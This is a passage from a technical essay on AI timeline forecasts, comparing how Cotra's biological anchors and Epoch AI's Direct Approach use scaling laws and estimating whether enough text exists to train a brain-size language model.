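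Some of the remaining uncertainty is easier to reduce. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing their results with those of an ideal judge would replace the staff's guesses at the slowdown factor with a measurement. It would also test the method's assumption that the factor stays constant as models improve. Convergence Analysis, which studies AI scenarios, tried other values for the slowdown factor and the text length in Epoch's interactive forecast. None seemed wildly implausible to the group, but some led to very different arrival dates.

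### Later changes to the method

Epoch AI introduced the correction for the upper bound in July 2023. The forecast's update log ends in March 2024, a month before Epoch researchers released the refit of the Chinchilla constants. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch intended to add the corrected constants to the interactive forecast. Convergence Analysis also ran a version of Epoch's code with those constants and got earlier dates for transformative AI, and much earlier ones when it restored the five excluded runs. Earlier dates are expected, given the lower compute estimates in the first table.

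Epoch AI does not seem to have withdrawn the Direct Approach, but it used a different source for its next major model. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), to which Barnett contributed, models how investment in AI could automate the economy. According to Epoch AI's documentation, its default estimate of the training compute at which AI could automate every task is 10^36.5 effective FLOP (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms), with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The team took these numbers from Cotra's biological anchors. Automating every task is a broader target than writing convincing papers, so the change is only weak evidence that the team had lost confidence in loss extrapolation.

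## What changes when model size is an input rather than a result?

Cotra chooses a model size first, so new evidence about scaling changes only how much data and compute a model of that size needs. Barnett and Besiroglu choose a target loss, so the same evidence can also change the size. *Now this is forecasting*, an Effective Altruism Forum introduction to Epoch's method, calls it direct because it predicts performance from measured scaling laws, and calls Cotra's method indirect because she estimates a stand-in for performance.

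Discovering a more efficient way to train lowers the compute requirement if the loss is fixed, but can raise it if the model size is fixed, as happened in 2022.

### Two opposite responses to Chinchilla

In nostalgebraist's 2022 discussion of the Chinchilla paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the researcher Jacob Hilton worked out what the paper's finding meant for Cotra's forecast. Her median rule has training data growing as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in proportion to N. For a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, proportional growth requires ten times as much data as Cotra's rule (100,000^0.2), and therefore ten times as much compute. Hilton thought this would push the forecast back by a few years, to the extent that someone relied on the neural network anchors.

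Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, expected the opposite overall effect, because the paper also showed that developers could reach any given performance with less compute than they had thought. nostalgebraist agreed that transformative AI should actually arrive sooner, unless developers ran short of data, but pointed out that Cotra's forecast would still move later. Her parameter count is that of a model that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, so it stays the same if smaller models get better.

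An example using the 2024 refit of the loss formula shows that both claims are right. The first row below is a brain-size model trained on the amount of data given by extrapolating the N^0.8 rule from GPT-3. All three rows lie far outside the range of the experiments, so only the comparison between them matters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
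| Brain-size, data growing as N^0.8 | 3×10^14 | 1.2×10^14 | 2.2×10^29 | 0.019 |
| Same loss, cheapest split | 3×10^13 | 4.2×10^14 | 7.6×10^28 | 0.019 |
| Brain-size, 20 tokens per parameter | 3×10^14 | 6×10^15 | 1.1×10^31 | 0.008 |

The model in the second row reaches the same loss as the first with a tenth of the parameters and about a third of the compute. If a forecaster instead keeps the first model's size, they have to use the model in the third row, which takes 50 times as much compute. The third model is much better than the first, but a forecast with a fixed model size does not account for that improvement.

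Hilton's factor of ten covers only the change in the exponent. The Chinchilla paper also raised the starting ratio of tokens to parameters, from GPT-3's 1.7 to about 20. At 3×10^14 parameters, the change in the exponent accounts for about a fourfold increase in data, and the higher starting ratio accounts for a nearly twelvefold increase.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) agreed with Hilton that a model of the size she had chosen would need more data than she had thought. One reader objected that discovering a better way to train models could not delay transformative AI, because developers could still use the old way. Another replied that the effect on the forecast depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If a brain-size model must be trained on the compute-optimal amount of data for its size, raising that amount makes the forecast date later. If the model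 must instead reach a particular loss, a more efficient scaling law makes the date earlier.

The objection isn't decisive, because Cotra uses her data rule to estimate how much training a brain-size model needs before it becomes transformative, not to describe a choice that developers make. Chinchilla might show that such a model would fall short if it were trained in the style of GPT-3, but it might equally show that a smaller, better-trained model would be enough. Kokotajlo drew the second conclusion and suggested lowering the parameter estimate. A comparison with the brain can't rule out that conclusion, because it can't show that no smaller network could do the work however long it trained.

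nostalgebraist went further and wrote that efficiency improvements of various kinds would lengthen Cotra's forecast. That is true of improvements that make it worth giving a model of a certain size more data. If researchers found a way for the same model to learn equally well from less data, the forecast would get shorter.

When model size is an input, evidence about what models can do affects it only if the forecaster revises it by judgement. Cotra did this in 2022. She had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most of AI research might be enough, and that this would take an appreciably smaller model. In the same update, she wrote that her method relied so much on brain computation that she had been unsure what it implied for near-term progress.

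### Does the allowance for better algorithms answer the complaint?

Cotra's forecast reduces the compute requirement each year to allow for better algorithms. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she asked how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task had fallen. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, each retrained until it matched the performance of the 2012 model. The compute needed to do this had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative task.

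Her forecast therefore starts with the compute required for a model of fixed size, then applies a yearly discount that researchers measured at fixed performance. The discount applies to total compute, and the model can shrink as that total falls. Under the 20:1 rule, for example, a hundredfold discount would correspond to a model with 3×10^13 parameters. In principle this answers nostalgebraist's complaint, because the forecast can account for gains from smaller, better-trained models.

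Cotra's discount also covers most of the gain from Chinchilla. According to the refit, the best split of compute would have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Cotra's rate of about 30% a year gives a 1.7-fold reduction over the two years to 2022. This supports Hilton's reply to Kokotajlo that Chinchilla fell well short of several years of progress beyond what people already expected, so it should bring the date forward by much less than Kokotajlo thought.

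The allowance stops working when a forecaster uses Chinchilla to raise the 2020 requirement but leaves the discount unchanged. In the example above, the requirement rises 50-fold, and a discount of 30% a year takes 15 years to offset that. The brain-size model would also be better, but the forecast leaves out that improvement. A consistent forecaster would either keep the old requirement and count Chinchilla as algorithmic progress, or raise the data requirement and reconsider whether the model still needs to be so large.

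The assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which discounts the compute required, has affected the forecast date more than either choice of model size. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one. John Crox reviewed Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and corrected its growth rates rather than its model size, using Epoch AI's measurements. This moved the forecast from Davidson's median of 2043 to 2030.

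### What a tenfold error in size does

A tenfold error in Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation changes her estimate of training compute 63-fold, because the model's parameter count and the compute needed to run it change together. Under the 20:1 rule, the estimate changes 100-fold, because training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. If only the parameter count is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate changes 6.3-fold under Cotra's rule.

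These errors add up across the range of plausible estimates of the brain's compute. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second spans four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in training compute under Cotra's rule and eight under the 20:1 rule.

The multiplier depends on the scaling exponent, which researchers have measured less well for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, than for text. For *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman trained agents of different sizes on simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training, so they rated each agent by the least compute a model of any size would need to reach the same score. On this measure, the best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between about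 0.4 and 0.8.

If model size N grows with compute C as C^e, a model ten times larger needs 10^(1/e) times as much compute, which is 18 times for an exponent of 0.8 and 316 times for 0.4. Going from a model the size of GPT-3 to one with 3×10^14 parameters would take about 10^4 times as much compute with the first exponent and 10^8 times with the second. Hilton and colleagues warned against taking their exponents literally because they had not tuned a separate training run for each compute budget, and they thought careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere. But they noted that Cotra's framework is particularly sensitive to this exponent because it extrapolates so far.

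More recent work has made such laws more reliable for short extrapolations. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found laws for two simulated environments that accurately predicted training runs with up to 100 times as much compute. But with an exponent of 0.5, going from GPT-3's size to Cotra's takes about three million times as much compute.

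In loss extrapolation, an error in model size comes from the target loss or the fitted constants, and its effect on compute depends on the source. If the gap between the target loss and E is 2.2 times too small, the refit gives a model ten times too large and compute about 90 times too high, much as in Cotra's method. By contrast, raising α by one standard error makes the central model six or seven times smaller but hardly changes the amount of data, so compute falls by only about the same factor.

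The data constants affect both methods. Besiroglu and colleagues warned that their correction might require revisions to earlier results, including some of Epoch's. The correction lowers estimated compute about 400-fold for the Direct Approach's central target, and about 50-fold for a forecaster who fixes model size at 3×10^14 parameters and uses the loss formula to calculate the amount of data.

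### The same models under both data rules

We can isolate the effect of the data rule by applying both rules to models of the same size with an effective horizon of one subjective second. This case is realistic because in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gives significant weight to a scenario that amounts to scaling language models to roughly the size of a brain, with about that horizon.

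The table includes two versions of Cotra's rule because her published figures imply different amounts of data. One uses the 10^14 data points that her compute medians imply for the middle model, and the other uses K = 1,700 from her worked example. Larger models take more computation to run, from 3.3×10^15 FLOP per subjective second for the smallest to 3.3×10^16 for the largest.

| Parameters | Cotra's rule, data from her medians | Cotra's rule, K = 1,700 | 20:1 rule |
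|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1.4×10^29 FLOP | 9×10^29 FLOP | 1.2×10^30 FLOP |
| 3×10^14 | 10^30 FLOP | 6.5×10^30 FLOP | 1.1×10^31 FLOP |
| 10^15 | 8.7×10^30 FLOP | 5.7×10^31 FLOP | 1.2×10^32 FLOP |

The first version is below the 20:1 rule by a factor of 9 to 14, and the second is within about a factor of two of it. *Biological Anchors*, a summary in Astral Codex Ten, supports the first version, since it gives the requirement as 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the horizon. It assigns that figure to a model with 10^15 parameters but keeps the running computation at 10^16 FLOP per second, so its calculation corresponds to the middle row.

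The two rules also use different units for data. A dense model performs 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so one with 3×10^14 parameters uses 6×10^14 FLOP per token. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, it processes about 17 tokens in that time, roughly three times as many as a person reads. Each of Cotra's one-second data points therefore corresponds to about 17 tokens, and her rule gives between 6 and 36 tokens per parameter, depending on the version, a range that includes the 20:1 rule.

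Cotra's formula leaves out the backward pass. Adding it raises her figures for the middle model to 3×10^30 and 2×10^31 FLOP, and the 20:1 rule gives a figure between them, 1.1×10^31. So for a dense language model with a one-second horizon, the Chinchilla result changes her estimate less than the argument about exponents suggests, and less than the uncertainty about K does.

This conversion applies only if the model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. At human reading speed it would perform only 3×10^15, so a forecaster has to decide whether to keep the parameter count or the running computation. Hilton and colleagues offer some evidence for keeping the computation. In their video game experiments, networks scaled by adding layers seemed to have a much smaller optimal size than those scaled by widening the layers. Most of that difference disappeared when they measured size in FLOP per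 forward pass instead of parameters.

### Where the largest estimates come from

With a one-second horizon, none of the estimates for the middle model is far above 10^31 FLOP, while Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon medians are 3×10^34 and 10^38. The difference comes almost entirely from the horizon. The medium horizon of 8.8 hours multiplies a starting figure of 10^30 FLOP by about 32,000, and the long horizon of a year multiplies it by about 32 million.

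No plausible error in model size has an effect this large. Under the 20:1 rule with a one-second horizon, a model would need 1.6×10^16 parameters to use 3×10^34 FLOP, which is about 50 times Cotra's central size. To use 10^38 FLOP, it would need 9×10^17 parameters, which is about 3,000 times her central size and well above her widest range of 10^13 to 10^17.

It is hard to tell from a task's length how much data it needs. Hilton and colleagues tested this with the handwritten digits by varying how far back the training method assigned credit for each reward, from one step to 256. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If the constant is 1,000 times what each step of horizon adds, a horizon of 1,000 steps only doubles the data. This is consistent with Cotra's formula, because she defined the effective horizon as the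 quantity that data requirements scale with. But a task can last 1,000 times longer than another without having an effective horizon anywhere near 1,000 times as long.

The digit task was artificial, since each image was independent of the last and the agent never had to explore. In more realistic settings, data needs can differ greatly even at the same model size. To use compute efficiently, a model had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task with a one-step horizon. Hilton and colleagues thought a plausible reason was that Dota 2 has a longer horizon, in a broad sense of the term.

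A longer horizon affects the forecast date less than it affects the compute required. Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon matters little compared with exponential growth. By its figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. A thousandfold longer horizon therefore delays the date by about five years at the expected rate and three at the actual one, as long as that growth continues. Under the 20:1 rule, a tenfold larger model delays it by about four and two years, respectively.

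The horizon also explains why Barnett and Besiroglu's model can be larger than Cotra's but need less compute. With the refit, their central model is seven times the size of Cotra's, but it needs about a hundredth of the compute of her medium-horizon median. If it had 3×10^14 parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.1×10^31 FLOP, and the gap in compute would grow from a factor of 100 to nearly 3,000.

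## How many tokens would a brain-size model need, and how much data exists?

By the 20:1 rule, a model with 3×10^14 parameters needs 6×10^15 training tokens, over 4,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Across the brain-size range, the requirement runs from 2×10^15 tokens for a model with 10^14 parameters to 2×10^16 for one with 10^15.

A person reading four words a second without stopping would take about 36 million years to read 6×10^15 tokens, at three quarters of a word per token. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study of the text available for training, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that pace, they would take about 64 years to write 6×10^15 tokens.

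### Why the scaling fits disagree fiftyfold

A forecaster can also get the data requirement from the fitted loss formula, without assuming a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Rearranging the condition for the optimum gives:

D = (βB × N^α / αA)^(1/β)

The table compares the 20:1 rule with the 2024 refit and with two versions of the original fit, one using the constants printed in the 2022 paper and the other using the more precise constants from its source file.

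| Basis | Tokens for 10^14 parameters | Tokens for 3×10^14 | Tokens for 10^15 | Tokens per parameter at 3×10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 refit | 1.3×10^15 | 3.7×10^15 | 1.2×10^16 | 12 |
| 20:1 rule | 2×10^15 | 6×10^15 | 2×10^16 | 20 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 2.6×10^16 | 9.7×10^16 | 4.1×10^17 | 320 |
| Original fit, as printed | 5.2×10^16 | 2.0×10^17 | 8.5×10^17 | 660 |

For the middle model, the printed constants imply a need for 54 times as much data as the refit does, because the two fits differ mainly in their data constants. Both fits give this model a size term between 0.004 and 0.005, and the data term has to fall to about the same level. Cutting the data term to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much data with the printed β of 0.28, but about 540 times as much with the refit's β of 0.3658.

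Within the range of the experiments, this makes little difference. A model with 400 million parameters needs only 1.5 times as much data under the printed constants as under the refit. At Chinchilla's size the ratio is six, and it continues to grow with model size. At 3×10^14 parameters, rounding accounts for a factor of two, and the rest comes from the fitting program stopping too early.

Since both causes are known mistakes, there is little reason to trust the figure of 2×10^17 tokens. The refit's estimate of 3.7×10^15 is much better supported but still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues considered 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their data, which means 1.2×10^15 to 1.2×10^16 tokens for a brain-size model. If the best ratio started at 20 at Chinchilla's budget and kept falling at the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found, it would be between 11 and 16 at brain size, close to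 the refit's 12.

### Was data already the limit in 2022?

Nearly all the large language models that Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed in early 2022 had trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. The largest had 530 billion parameters and had trained on 270 billion tokens. The first of their three approaches to estimating the optimal amount of training data gave 11 trillion tokens for a model of about that size. They wrote that the projected amounts of data were far beyond what anyone was using.

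Later that year, nostalgebraist argued that data had replaced model size as the limit on progress, and that good text would soon run short. The published loss formula strongly supported the first claim. With its printed constants, training on 300 billion tokens leaves a data term of 0.25, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than the 1.937 predicted for Chinchilla.

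The refit makes the limit less strict. With 300 billion training tokens, it gives an infinitely large model a loss of 1.949, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla, so a finite model trained on that much text could have matched Chinchilla's loss. It would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. More text was therefore not the only way to improve a model in 2022, but it took far less compute than adding parameters.

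Text also turned out to be easier to find than the argument suggested. By 2024, Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as were used for GPT-3. A brain-size model would need 400 times as many tokens as Llama 3.

### Measuring the public web

Villalobos and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, first estimated how many pages Google's search engine indexes. They chose 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and measured what share of pages in a large web sample contained each word. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each one. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 200 million results, for example, the index should have about 200 billion pages. The 100 words gave a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

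Judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes. Combining the central values gives 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each step, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The page count is the least certain step. The team used the result counts that Google supplies to software, which were about twice as high as those it shows people who search for the same words, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one observatory of online languages puts English's true share of web content at 20%. If so, the web could be up to 2.25 times larger than the estimate.

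Two other estimates give rough limits on the size of the indexed web. It must be at least as large as Common Crawl, which has 75 billion distinct addresses holding about 130 trillion tokens. For an upper limit, the team used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the results to get 3,100 trillion tokens. That total includes text behind logins, which search engines can't reach.

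### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages, and leaving it out usually improves a model. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, a model did best when its developers kept only a tenth of the raw crawl. The team concluded that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training.

They then raised their estimate because a model can learn more from a text by training on it several times. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. The team lowered the top of this range to 5 because getting the full benefit would take an impractical number of passes.

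Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a web page that accompanied the 2024 revision of the study, gives the result as about 300 trillion tokens (3×10^14), with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. As a rough check, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and counting each one three times gives about 300 trillion. The central figure therefore represents about 100 trillion different tokens, which repetition makes equivalent to 300 trillion fresh ones. The scaling fits also measure data in fresh tokens, because DeepMind trained its models without repeating any text, so 300 trillion is the right number to compare with the requirement.

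The 2022 version of the study put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. The team assumed that about half of any good dataset had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. Such a large revision within two years is a reason to take the width of the new interval seriously. The revised study expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

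The web's growth won't close the gap soon. Google's index has stayed roughly the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits the index. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock of text grows between 0% and 10% a year. Even at 10%, the stock would take 31 years to grow from 3×10^14 tokens to the 6×10^15 that a brain-size model needs.

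### Private text

Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, disputes this and notes that almost all current models learned from the public web. Most of what people write is private or behind a login.

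Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms from the number of posts. Facebook's three billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which the researchers put at 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. They made similar estimates for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to get four estimates for all platforms together. These ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. Because the estimates differ by as much as a factor of 20, the method can give only an order of magnitude.

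Messages add about the same amount. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, averaging 5.66 words each. The study converts this to 4.5 tokens per message, but it multiplies by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing, which would give about 7. This correction raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion. With either figure, several years of messages come to a quadrillion tokens (10^15) or more.

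The indexed web, closed platforms and messages together contain up to 3×10^15 tokens, half of what the brain-size model needs. But this total counts raw text. If the usable share and the gain from repetition were the same as for the web, it would be equivalent to about 1.8×10^15 tokens of training data.

The total excludes email, which could add substantially to it. The team assumed that a tenth of all emails are unique and average 50 words, which gives 625 trillion tokens. They compared this figure with the stocks on closed platforms, but it covers only one year of email. A decade at that rate would come to about 6×10^15 tokens before filtering, as many as the 20:1 rule requires. However, the one-in-ten share is a guess, and few emails would teach a model much.

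Developers will probably train on very little of this text. Villalobos and colleagues consider its use a grave violation of users' privacy and expect legal challenges. The text also belongs to competing companies, so no single developer could train a model on all of it.

### Images, audio and video

To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as 30 tokens. This is roughly the geometric mean of two figures. An earlier study estimated that an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text, while the software that prepares images for neural networks often turns each one into hundreds of tokens, many of them redundant. People take a trillion or two photographs a year, so a decade of photographs, including unpublished ones, is equivalent to a few hundred trillion tokens, about as much as the usable public text.

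The study treats each second of video as one image, worth 30 tokens. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Ten years of uploads would therefore come to 300 trillion tokens, but the study gives 100 trillion. It then assumes that YouTube has 7% of all video, in line with its share of internet traffic, and lists 1,350 trillion tokens for the whole web. With the multiplication corrected, the total is about 4,000 trillion (4×10^15), slightly more than the refit's requirement for a brain-size model.

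That total probably overstates the supply, because one second of video usually looks much like the next. Most of the useful information may be in the soundtrack, which can be converted to tokens by counting spoken words, as can other audio. A fast speaker says about 160 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. If every video contained nonstop speech at that rate, YouTube would hold about 30 trillion tokens of speech, and all online video about 450 trillion. Counted this way, audio and video would roughly double the stock of public text, and the brain-size model would still need several times more.

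Developers could also record new video. Manufacturers made about seven billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, the footage would amount to about 6×10^18 tokens, a thousand times the requirement. Astronomy and genomics produce data on a similar scale. Nobody knows how much a model would learn about language or reasoning from such recordings, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of their value. The models in the forecasts would need data from which they could learn to do human work, which is far scarcer.

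### Training sets in 2026

Some developers publish the number of tokens they trained on. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion for its largest model and 32 trillion for a smaller one, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used 15.5 trillion for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025), and wrote in that report that high-quality human data was increasingly limited. It then continued training that model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to produce the successor in *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

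These counts aren't exactly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, using a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. Its developers calculate that the same text would make more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they tested. A difference of about a fifth is small compared with the data shortfall for a brain-size model.

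Disclosed training datasets have grown more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues expected. They found that the datasets of notable language models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and estimated that the largest in 2024 typically had 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest datasets of 2026 would have about 58 trillion tokens, nearly twice DeepSeek's 33 trillion. This comparison is weak because OpenAI and Google did not disclose the dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and an undisclosed dataset may well be larger than DeepSeek's.

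DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable stock. If DeepSeek repeated nothing and used only public human text, it used about a third of the distinct tokens in that stock. By Epoch AI's estimate, developers still had unused public text, but not enough for another tenfold increase.

### The shortfall

The next table divides each requirement by three supplies: usable public text (3×10^14 tokens), public and private text combined, excluding email, after the same adjustments (1.8×10^15), and DeepSeek's training set (3.3×10^13).

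| Model and rule | Tokens needed | Multiple of public text | Multiple of public and private text | Multiple of DeepSeek's training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 parameters, 20:1 rule | 2×10^15 | 7 | 1.1 | 61 |
| 3×10^14, 2024 refit | 3.7×10^15 | 12 | 2 | 110 |
| 3×10^14, 20:1 rule | 6×10^15 | 20 | 3.3 | 180 |
| 10^15, 20:1 rule | 2×10^16 | 67 | 11 | 610 |
| 3×10^14, original fit, unrounded | 9.7×10^16 | 320 | 54 | 2,900 |
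| 3×10^14, original fit, as printed | 2×10^17 | 660 | 110 | 6,000 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3×10^14 parameters needs about 20 times as much public text as exists. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for the stock of public text, the shortfall ranges from 6-fold to 60-fold. Public text comes close to being enough only if every uncertain number is favourable. In that case, a model with 10^14 parameters needs 1.3×10^15 tokens by the refit, and the stock is 10^15 tokens, the top of the interval.

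Both ways of choosing a model size require more text than is publicly available. Cotra's data rule, with a one-second horizon and about 17 tokens per data point, gives between 1.7×10^15 and 1.1×10^16 tokens for the middle model, or 6 to 36 times the public stock. The Direct Approach's central target requires a larger model, which by the refit needs 2.3×10^16 tokens, or 77 times the stock. Neither forecast treats the supply of text as a limit, so both in effect rely on developers finding other data or learning to use less.

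### The largest model that the text could train

At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 3×10^14 tokens is enough to train a dense model with 1.5×10^13 (15 trillion) parameters. That is a twentieth of Cotra's central size and 86 times the size of GPT-3. Training it would take 2.7×10^28 FLOP, about 400 times less than the 1.1×10^31 FLOP that the same rule gives for the brain-size model. Across Epoch AI's interval for the stock, the largest model ranges from 5 trillion to 50 trillion parameters.

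The central figure rises to 22 trillion with the refit and falls to 1.4 trillion with the printed constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' projection agrees with the 20:1 rule: a model with 10 trillion parameters would use 216 trillion tokens, nearly three quarters of the stock.

In practice, the text would run out at a smaller model size, because developers often train models on more than the optimal amount of data. A smaller model trained for longer costs less to run, which matters once millions of people use it. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, and Villalobos and colleagues thought five times was a reasonable guess for future models. At five times the optimal number, the stock of text would be enough for a model with only 3 trillion parameters.

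Models of roughly that size already exist. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, counting all the parameters it stores. A dense model of the same size would need 56 trillion tokens at the 20:1 ratio, which the public web could supply. At five times that ratio, it would need 280 trillion tokens, nearly all of the public web.

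## Can a brain-size model be trained on less data than the optimum?

A brain-size model can be trained on less data than the optimum, which is only the amount that minimizes the compute needed to reach a given loss. A developer who is short of text can still train a large model on it and accept a worse result. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's central estimate of 3×10^14 usable tokens would provide one token per parameter for a model with 3×10^14 parameters.

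### The loss on the text that exists

With N and D both at 3×10^14, the 2024 refit of the loss formula gives:

L − E = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0044 + 0.0106 = 0.0150

The data term makes up 70% of the total, and it is also the larger term in other fits. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted constants to a different collection of web text. Their constants give 0.0041 for size and 0.0117 for data. The original Chinchilla constants, unrounded, give 0.005 for size and 0.031 for data.

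With the 6×10^15 tokens given by the 20:1 rule, the same model would come within 0.0080 of E, so the shortage of data nearly doubles the avoidable loss. It also cuts training compute by a factor of 20, from 1.1×10^31 to 5.4×10^29 FLOP.

Reaching a gap of 0.0150 takes at least 3×10^29 FLOP, with a model of 6.2×10^13 parameters trained on 8.2×10^14 tokens. The brain-size model reaches the same gap with only about 1.8 times as much compute and little more than a third of the text.

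The next table keeps the data at 3×10^14 tokens and changes the model's size.

| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Loss above E | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5×10^13 | 0.0126 | 0.0106 | 0.0232 | 2.7×10^28 |
| 3×10^13 | 0.0099 | 0.0106 | 0.0205 | 5.4×10^28 |
| 10^14 | 0.0065 | 0.0106 | 0.0171 | 1.8×10^29 |
| 3×10^14 | 0.0044 | 0.0106 | 0.0150 | 5.4×10^29 |
| 10^15 | 0.0029 | 0.0106 | 0.0135 | 1.8×10^30 |
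| Infinite | 0 | 0.0106 | 0.0106 | Infinite |

A model a third the size of the brain-size model has a loss only 0.002 higher. Even the smallest model, in the first row, has a loss only 0.008 higher, or 0.4% of the total, with a twentieth of the parameters. Small differences in loss can matter, though. By the same formula, Gopher and Chinchilla differ by 0.026. With Epoch's median slowdown for human judges, the brain-size model would pass as human for about 6,200 tokens and the smallest model for about 4,000. That improvement would require 20 times as much compute.

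The shortage affects the two kinds of forecast differently. The Direct Approach's central target is 0.0044 above E, and no model can reach it on this text, because the data term alone is more than twice that gap. Even an infinitely large model would need 3.3×10^15 tokens to reach the target. In Cotra's method, the shortage would make the model worse, and it might no longer be transformative.

The table probably overstates the benefit of extra parameters, because that benefit depends on the amount of data, as Videau and colleagues found. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in models of five sizes, each trained on four amounts of text from 100 million to 400 million tokens, with the training tuned separately for each combination. Larger models gained more from the extra text, so increasing model size helps less when text is scarce.

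### Training on the same text many times

Epoch AI's estimate already includes about three passes over roughly 10^14 distinct tokens. A developer could repeat the text more often, but the model would learn less from each additional pass.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured this decline with more than 400 models, the largest of which had 8.7 billion parameters. Up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text. When they trained the largest model four times on 44 billion tokens, its final loss was only 0.5% higher than after a single pass over 178 billion. They summarised the results in a formula:

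D′ = U + 15.4U(1 − e^(−R/15.4))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. With four passes, D′ is 3.7 times U, and with 16 passes it is 10.6 times U. D′ never exceeds 16.4 times U, however often the developer repeats the text.

Repeating 10^14 distinct tokens can therefore provide the equivalent of at most about 1.6×10^15 distinct tokens. A model with 3×10^14 parameters needs more than twice that many by the refit and about four times as many by the 20:1 rule. A model with 10^14 parameters needs 1.3×10^15 tokens by the refit, which about 24 passes over the data would supply.

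Repeating text reduces the amount of fresh text needed but doesn't reduce compute, because the model has to process every token again. Sixty passes would take the central brain-size model close to the ceiling. They would use 1.1×10^31 FLOP, as much as training on enough fresh text, but the loss would end up 0.0102 above E instead of 0.0080.

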